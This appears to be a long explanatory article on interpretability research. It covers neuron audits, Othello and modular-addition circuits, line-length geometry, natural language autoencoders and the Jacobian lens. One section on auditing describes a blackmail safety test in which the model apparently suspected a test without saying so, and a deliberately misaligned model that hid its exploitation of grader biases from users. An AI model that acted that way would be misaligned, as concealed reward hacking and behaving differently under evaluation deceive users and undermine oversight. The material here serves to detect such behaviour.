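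Looking at a unit's effects can also make it easier to understand. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active in a question about a password-cracking program and in one about the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and tradition names John as the Gospel's author. The neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, but an automated description of when it is active does not mention John. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

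### Cammarata's audit

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that many neurons only look polysemantic because researchers described them badly. If he is right, the case for SAEs is weaker and the human-concept standard may be easier to meet. Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view. He co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which presented famous examples of polysemantic neurons, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

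A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. The new description is convincing because it covers things that are neither cats nor cars, and fits what suppresses the neuron as well as what activates it.

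Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training images the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judges 99–100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable in the improved version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible too, though smaller networks had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

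In another test that 高 describes, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The theory of superposition predicts that a network with so few neurons will pack unrelated features together. But all ten neurons were still interpretable, and one of them replaced about ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

For language models, he gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He attributes many of the offshoots to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's job spreads step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and later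 to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose 1,000 passages activate it, 900 about the *Titanic*, 60 about other voyages and 40 about steam engines. A grader who reads only the 100 strongest examples will probably find one job. Someone who reads all 1,000 could count three, or label them all "the age of steamships" and count one. Cammarata reports that in the small sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activity. He advises against treating any single score as precise.

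The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress on one scale, because the two projects used different models, tools and criteria. The higher figure supports only the claim that a determined investigator with good tools can find a sensible theme for most neurons in this model. Such an investigator might be able to find a theme in anything, and we can rule that out only if the descriptions predict new cases.

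*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports some tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since a passage about ships differs from most other text in many ways. Passages about ferries and cruise liners would be a harder test of a *Titanic* description. A harder test that the paper did include was to write new text from the description, and some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper also supports Cammarata's caution about counting, noting that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept. It concludes that most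 neurons have a single or dominant function, though some really do have several.

Critics have so far focused on other parts of the case. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used, and whether the descriptions would hold for gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or patterns the model has never encountered. The point resembles Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding about labelled pictures. It matters for safety because people most need explanations when a model is given unusual input.

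inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, examines the companion paper's claim that few neurons matter at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one part of the model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In 23 models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons were needed to stay within the same limit. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number, from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if every part had a good name. inneratom-ai has announced a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

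*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports the opposite of Cammarata's result for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Directions that combine many neurons gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than those from single neurons. But AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, and Cammarata thinks the design of early networks made them harder to interpret, so the result is weak evidence about recent models.

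The findings on neurons and on SAEs also concern different parts of a language model. Each layer contains a block of neurons that reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its results back to it. Cammarata and Goodfire describe the neurons, while Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlapping features in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs more compression. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. Researchers may therefore need a learned dictionary to study the residual stream but not to study the neurons.

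Cammarata's results are the best support so far for the descriptive claim that units mostly match concepts people can recognize. They give less support to scoring units against a fixed list. Because "cat" and "car" were on everybody's list, researchers for years classified a detector of V shapes as incoherent. Cammarata found the better description by examining what raised and lowered the neuron's activity. People already had the concept he needed but had not thought to try it.

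## Models whose full computation can be checked

Cammarata's percentages depend on a judgment about what counts as one job for a neuron. When a network is small or its task is narrow, researchers can sometimes avoid such judgments. They work out how part of the network computes its answers, write that procedure as a formula, and replace the part with the formula. If the network's answers stay the same, the formula is a good account of that part, whether or not it resembles a concept people already had. Researchers can then check their first guesses against the model's own computation, which serves as the ground truth.

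### Black and white or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. When a player traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the player flips the trapped discs to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of the squares played, so the model never saw a board or the rules. After training, its first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

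Tracking the discs would help a model predict legal moves, so Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only take a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, misclassified more than 20% of the squares at every layer. The same kind of probe on an untrained network misclassified at least 27%. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

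In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but changed the labels instead of the probe. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for these labels misclassified only 0.4% of the squares at the best layer, whereas a linear probe for black and white misclassified 25% in the same tests.

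| Whose turn? | In the model's terms | In an onlooker's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Black's | Mine | Black |
| Black's | Yours | White |
| White's | Mine | White |
| White's | Yours | Black |

This table has the same form as the one for "green" and "grue", with the player's turn in place of the date. It also shows why the first linear probe failed. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when m × t is −1. A linear probe can add weighted values of m and t, but it cannot multiply m by t. Whatever weights it uses, its average result is the same for the two "black" rows as for the two "white" rows, so it can't separate them. The nonlinear probe could do the multiplication itself, which made the model's representation look more complicated than it was.

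Both teams confirmed their accounts by changing the model's activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them until their nonlinear probe read one square as having changed colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method also worked for positions that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg simply added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations and got 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change.

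The first intervention therefore succeeded even though its labels were not the ones the model used. On any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also switches it between "mine" and "yours", so the test could not distinguish the two descriptions. It showed that the model used information about the board, but not which categories it used to represent that information.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg warn against "projecting our preconceptions", though they add that their labels make perfect sense in hindsight, since the game is the same for both players. They also unexpectedly found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Their account is still incomplete. Late in the game, the model often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board, so it may also use a shortcut. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and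 Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without labels.

### Addition on a clock face

Researchers have come closer to a full account of a network that does modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, but the network uses angles.

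1. It turns each number into a position on a circle. For some whole number k, let w be k/113 of a full turn. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines the two positions into the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

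3. It gives every possible answer c a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The correct answer gets the highest score, 1, because a + b − c is then either 0 or 113, and both correspond to a whole number of turns.
4. It repeats this for several values of k and adds up the scores.

On a 12-hour clock, a shift that starts at 8 and lasts 5 hours ends at 1. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.866. The number 5 becomes 150°, with a cosine of −0.866 and a sine of 0.5. The identities give

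cos = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(0.5) = 0.866

sin = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(0.5) = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The wrap-around needs no separate step, because 390° and 30° are the same position.

On a single circle with 30° steps, the correct answer, 1 o'clock, scores only slightly higher than its neighbours (1 versus 0.87). Adding a second circle with 150° steps widens the gap.

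| Candidate answer | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbours are even harder to separate. The network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues analysed used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's output.

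The strongest evidence comes from removing and replacing parts of the network. The intact network's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, was about 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five frequencies lowered it by 70%. The output depends on ten directions in the neurons' activations, one sine and one cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy.

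The explanation also clarified how the network learned, which the researchers had not used to find the explanation. The network first memorized its training examples and learned to add unfamiliar pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. The improvement looked sudden, but by tracking the five frequencies, Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that the circular method had been developing gradually since about pass 1,400. The late jump came as the network shed what it had memorized.

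### Two algorithms with the same circles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the Clock and describe another, the Pizza, that networks can learn from the same data. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. A transformer's attention mechanism controls how much information moves from one position in the input to another. A network with ordinary attention learned the Clock. When the researchers kept attention the same for every input, the network learned the Pizza.

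Both networks arrange the numbers on circles, but the Pizza then finds the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 5 add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoint lies in the direction 195° clockwise from 12. The numbers 10 and 3 also add up to 1 o'clock, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 15°. Every pair with this total has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, and each other total has its own line. Each line runs through a pair of opposite slices, and the network finds the answer from the pair that contains the midpoint.

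The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. For example, 2 and 8 add up to 10, and 3 and 9 add up to 12, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are close, so the network combines several circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three.

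The two methods give each answer c different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.71 for 8 and 5 and zero for 2 and 8. A Pizza network's score for the correct answer should therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are. It did in the network with fixed attention. For each of that network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the output, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

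That 75% shows why relying on goodness of fit is risky. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula could easily have taken it for a correct but slightly noisy explanation. Finding the right units would not have exposed the mistake either, because both networks contain circles.

Whether the networks use different algorithms depends partly on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers networks with different circuits. But explaining why a particular network gets 2 + 8 wrong requires a more detailed account of that network's circuit.

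### Arithmetic in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar circles in three language models trained on general text (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B). The models had to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, activations along one direction increase steadily with the number. The activations also repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number by its position on one line and four circles, one for each period. For example, 36 and 86 share a position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 because they have the same last digit, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 100.

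To test this, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the first number changed. They replaced the activation for that number and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. Inserting the real activation for the original number raised it by 8.34. Inserting only the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the best nine-dimensional summary found by a standard statistical method. A curve built from powers of the number, without any circles, raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, so the result isn't due to the formula's flexibility.

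Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by a form of the Clock, but this part of their case is less complete. They show that a helix for a + b appears at the end of the input and that later layers read the answer from it. But like Nanda, Chan and colleagues, they could not isolate the multiplications that would produce this helix. The helix was also a worse summary than the statistical one when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0, which suggests that the model represents more about numbers than the helix captures.

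Other researchers explain arithmetic in language models by heuristics, or rules of thumb. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, attribute the models' mistakes to a heuristic that looks only one digit ahead. Suppose a model writes the answer to 147 + 255 from left to right. The first digit depends on whether the tens carry. The tens add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do, and the units are two digits ahead. The heuristic works fairly well for two numbers but fails for sums of more than two, where carrying is more complicated. A model could use both helices and heuristics, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

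*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku works through simple tasks, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes the results. The researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the sum roughly and the other works out its last digit. If the first path narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, say, and the second gave a last digit of 5, only 95 would fit. Before finding this, the researchers had considered that the model might have memorized the answer or might use the method taught in school.

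When someone asks Claude how it got 95, however, it describes adding the ones digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating. A researcher who took Claude's explanation as the ground truth would look for a unit that carries the 1 and could miss the two paths.

The two paths resemble parts of the helix, since the circle with period 10 gives the last digit and the line gives the approximate size. But the studies used different models, so the resemblance is only suggestive. Anthropic's evidence is also less direct than a full account of a small network. Its method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, and traces the steps there. Anthropic says the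 method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts.

### Measuring a line of text

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to compute whether the next word will fit, though its input does not show how many characters each word has. In one example from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "aluminum", with its space and full stop, takes up ten characters, so Claude 3.5 Haiku starts a new line, although a shorter word such as "tin" would have fitted.

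Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and made little progress. They trained some of them to find quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of the position in the line and the line's width. They also looked for the character count along a straight line. They then made progress with a learned dictionary of features, built using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of its features responded to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65, which suggested that each feature covered a section of a single curve.

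The averages of the model's activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie close to a curve that twists through six dimensions. If they lay along a straight line, keeping 41 and 42 far enough apart to distinguish would make the activation for 150 enormous. A winding curve keeps neighbouring counts apart in much less space. It also allows the model to compare two quantities by rotating one curve against another. Some attention components rotate the curve for the current count so that each count aligns with a slightly larger line width, and they respond strongly when the end of the line is near.

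A linear probe had nevertheless predicted the count very well, explaining 98.5% of the variance, because a probe can predict a quantity from a curved representation without capturing the curve's shape. The high score therefore didn't show that the representation was linear. In Othello, a linear probe scored low even though the representation was linear, because the labels were wrong.

Interventions supported the new account. Replacing the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where a line break came next. The researchers also created what they call a visual illusion. Some components that normally respond to the previous line break could also respond to "@@", a marker programmers use in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose,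 without changing the line's length, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. The researchers tried 180 other pairs of characters and found that a few, mostly ones that look like code, also disrupted the prediction, while most had only moderate effects.

An idealized helix is a better guess than the straight line for the shape of the model's activations, but it is still a simplification. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the helix explained 69% of the activations' variance for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. Removing the helix had little effect in the shorter range. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the model so that its activations followed a chosen shape. Its line breaks had an error of 7.3 characters with the helix and 8.4 with an evenly spaced line, compared with 4.6 when they trained it directly on the task.

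### Whether only the understandable cases get published

In all these studies the obvious guess was wrong or incomplete, but people could state a better one in mathematics they already knew. This suggests that models often use units that people can describe but would not have thought to put on a list of labels. This evidence could be biased, however, if researchers publish only the cases they manage to understand.

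The best evidence for this objection comes from modular addition itself, one of the simplest tasks in the field. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks on it and reported how many arranged the numbers on circles, as the well-understood networks do. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers did, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In others the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, though these networks also added perfectly. They filtered these networks out of their main analysis and left them for future study.

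These shares don't apply to all networks. Zhong and colleagues deliberately varied the width of the networks and the strength of attention, and they set a strict threshold for what counted as a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues found broadly similar results when they changed the number of layers, the amount of data and the number at which the sums wrap around. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why training reliably produces circular features in simple two-layer networks. Circles therefore appear across a range of networks, though other solutions are common in some set-ups.

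Researchers also choose which tasks to study. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is harder for other modular operations, because not all of them have a known formula that a network could be using. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviours that a model performs consistently well, since these probably have clearer mechanisms. That is sensible advice for making discoveries, but it makes the published cases a poor sample of what models do.

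Selection could also exaggerate how often human guesses fail, because a paper is more interesting when the model turns out to use an unexpected method than when it does what everyone assumed. Researchers therefore can't tell from the published cases how often the expected unit is wrong, or how often people can describe the right one. To estimate either, they would have to choose networks and tasks in advance, write down their guesses, and report every failure.

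The individual results hold even if the cases are unrepresentative, because one network is enough to show that a probe can fail when its labels are slightly wrong, or that a wrong formula can explain 75% of the variance. A full account of a model's computation can also be useful in practice. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) worked out how a small model adds six-digit numbers, then copied its weights into a larger model and trained the larger model mostly on subtraction. The larger model was accurate and reused the addition circuits for both addition and subtraction.

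It is much harder to conclude that existing mathematics is enough for other tasks. Sums, board positions and line lengths have exact descriptions before anyone examines the model, so researchers know which quantities to vary and can replace part of the network with a formula. Gurnee and colleagues say that their geometric approach becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to express as a known quantity. Even in the line-breaking task, they found no geometric description of how the model chooses the next word, and relied on named features for that part.

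## How much of a model's internal state can be put into words

Researchers can check a formula for addition or line length against a network, but nobody has a formula for most of what a language model represents. The obvious alternative is to describe it in words. If a written description could capture everything in an activation, people could describe the model in a language they already know, even if no single unit matched a single word. Several recent methods translate activations into text, so researchers can estimate how much the text leaves out.

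### From an activation to text and back

One way to test a description is to see whether a reader can reconstruct what it describes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* to build natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA has two parts, which start as copies of the model under study.

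1. The verbalizer receives a single activation, h, in place of one word of its prompt, and writes a description, z, of up to about 500 tokens. It does not see the text that the model was reading.
2. The reconstructor sees only z and turns it back into a list of numbers, AR(z).
3. The loss is the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

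The researchers train the reconstructor by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss. They can't do this for the verbalizer because it outputs whole words, which can't change by a tiny amount, so they use reinforcement learning instead. The verbalizer writes descriptions, each description gets a higher reward the closer its reconstruction is to h, and training makes highly rewarded descriptions more likely.

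The fraction of variance explained is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gave a loss of 1 and the NLA gave 0.3, the fraction would be 0.7. The NLAs in the paper explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or faithful. The loss could be just as low if the verbalizer and reconstructor used a private code. The verbalizer also writes nonsense at first, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained the two parts to translate between the real activations and these guesses. This initial training alone brought the fraction to about 0.3–0.4. Some early NLAs that skipped it gradually began to write garbled text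 even as their scores rose.

The researchers checked for a hidden code in the finished NLAs' descriptions by rewording them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

### Whether the descriptions are true

If a description captures something the model uses, editing the description should change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results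 to the model's activation. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines made little sense.

The edit might have worked only by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second test avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but added a note that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. This is better evidence that the description captured a reason for the model's choice. But the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work on the public version of the model.

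The descriptions also contain many false statements, which the researchers call confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA was correct in 64% of its claims about a text's theme, 28% of its claims about people or things in the text, and 24% of its claims about details. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true. These figures cover only claims that anyone can check against the text. The accuracy of claims about what the model is doing with the text could be higher or lower, because nobody can check them in the same way.

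In the same work, the researchers tested whether a description has to be true to be useful for reconstruction. They trained one NLA for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the usual guesses, and another on guesses that Claude had tried to make false but related to the text.

| | Practised on ordinary guesses | Practised on falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
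| True claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Fraction of variance explained afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well, although 99.3% of its claims were false. The first NLA became less truthful during reinforcement learning even as its reconstructions improved. One likely reason that false descriptions can still produce good reconstructions is that the last paragraph of a description usually covers the last word the model has read, and that word tended to be quoted correctly even in Claude's false claims. An NLA trained only on these last paragraphs reached 0.67.

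A fraction of 0.7 therefore does not mean that the text truthfully describes 70% of what is in the activation. The Opus 4.6 NLA has a lower fraction, 0.61, but its descriptions are far more truthful than those of the small NLAs. The small NLAs also had little training data, so larger models may not fail in the same ways.

Competition maths problems are a harder test because the correct intermediate steps are known. On these problems, the open NLAs for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models sometimes mention a suitable formula or an intermediate value but rarely describe a coherent solution. Even the correct steps could be guesses based on information in the activation about the question and the answer.

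### Audits with NLAs

An unreliable description can still be useful if it suggests something researchers can check by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model began its answer, and before the question contained any obvious clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence for the NLA, because the examples exist independently of its descriptions.

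Descriptions of what a model believes are harder to confirm. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 can blackmail an engineer. In one run it declined without mentioning that the situation might be a test, but the NLA described the situation as a constructed scenario. The researchers acknowledge that they can't check this against any ground truth, because nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly, so they tested whether signs of suspicion in the NLA's descriptions changed when they should.

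The researchers described the activations at 50 random places in the model's response in each transcript, and counted the transcript as suspicious if any description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were suspicious in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion of a test. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work were suspicious, and both were about designing evaluations. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards signs of a test and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the test questions more realistic.

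These comparisons support using the measure to rank tests, but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. Checking 100 places instead of 50 could raise the count but not lower it. In the blackmail test, the measure fell below the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested, partly because 50 random places could easily miss the relevant sentence.

The researchers also tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. This model had learned from invented documents that the programs scoring its answers had 52 biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. It had also learned to exploit most of these biases while hiding this from users. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded about 12–15% of the time with an NLA, four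 to five times the rate with other tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. An NLA also raised the success rate when the agent could search all of the training data, but not when it could search only the earliest part, which contained the invented documents, because searching there worked well by itself.

This NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already contained what that model had learned. It could have been repeating this knowledge rather than reading it from a particular activation. That would matter little to an auditor studying what the model had learned, but it would matter to someone studying what the model was doing at one moment.

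### Words the model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens takes less compute than an NLA and measures something narrower, which is what words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes how to build it.

1. At the last layer, the model turns its activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The score for token w is u_w · h_final, where u_w is a list of weights for that token.
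2. A small change δ to an activation h at an earlier layer changes h_final by about Jδ. J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in h_final changes for each unit of change in each number in h.
3. The Jacobian is different for every text, so the researchers average it over 1,000 texts. They include the effect of the activation at each position t on that position and on every later position t′:

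   J̄ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

4. The direction for token w is v_w = u_w J̄. The lens ranks tokens roughly by v_w · h and lists those at the top.

Suppose an activation contains only two numbers. In one text, a unit increase in the first raises the score for "rabbit" by 2, and a unit increase in the second raises it by 3. In another text, the effects are 2 and −3. Averaging these effects across the two texts gives 2 for the first number and 0 for the second, so the lens links only the first to "rabbit". This is useful for finding what generally prepares the model to say a word. But the second number had the larger effect in both texts, so the lens can miss a concept whose effect on words depends on the context.

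Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights. They limit the number of directions because the vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has dimensions. Without the limit, a sum could reproduce almost any activation, so the J-space would exclude almost nothing.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. The 60–80% figure for NLAs is compatible with this because the two methods use words in different ways. The J-space figure covers what a simple sum of about 25 fixed directions can capture, whereas an NLA uses hundreds of tokens, whose order matters, and a large network to interpret them. Neither percentage measures the share of a model's concepts that have names.

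### What a model can do without its J-space

The J-space matters more than you would expect from its share of the variance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when given "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. Swaps like this worked in 70% of 50 two-step questions.

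They also measured a model's representation of a concept and divided it into the part inside the J-space, which typically made up only 6–7% of the variance, and the part outside. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping only the inside part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping only the outside part.

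Other tasks do not depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French".

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
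| Say whether the passage switches language, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The model must still represent the passage's language somewhere else, since it goes on writing Spanish.

To suppress the J-space more generally, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each position in a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. The model could still write fluently, classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. With the strongest suppression, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

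Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes a thought available to the rest of the brain. They take no position on whether models have experiences. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes a model's computation more simply, as a graph whose nodes are concepts. For example, to work out (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, a model needs a node for seven. If the lens detects such nodes, we should expect removing them to disrupt multi-step reasoning, whether or not the model resembles a brain.

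### Audits with the lens, and its limits

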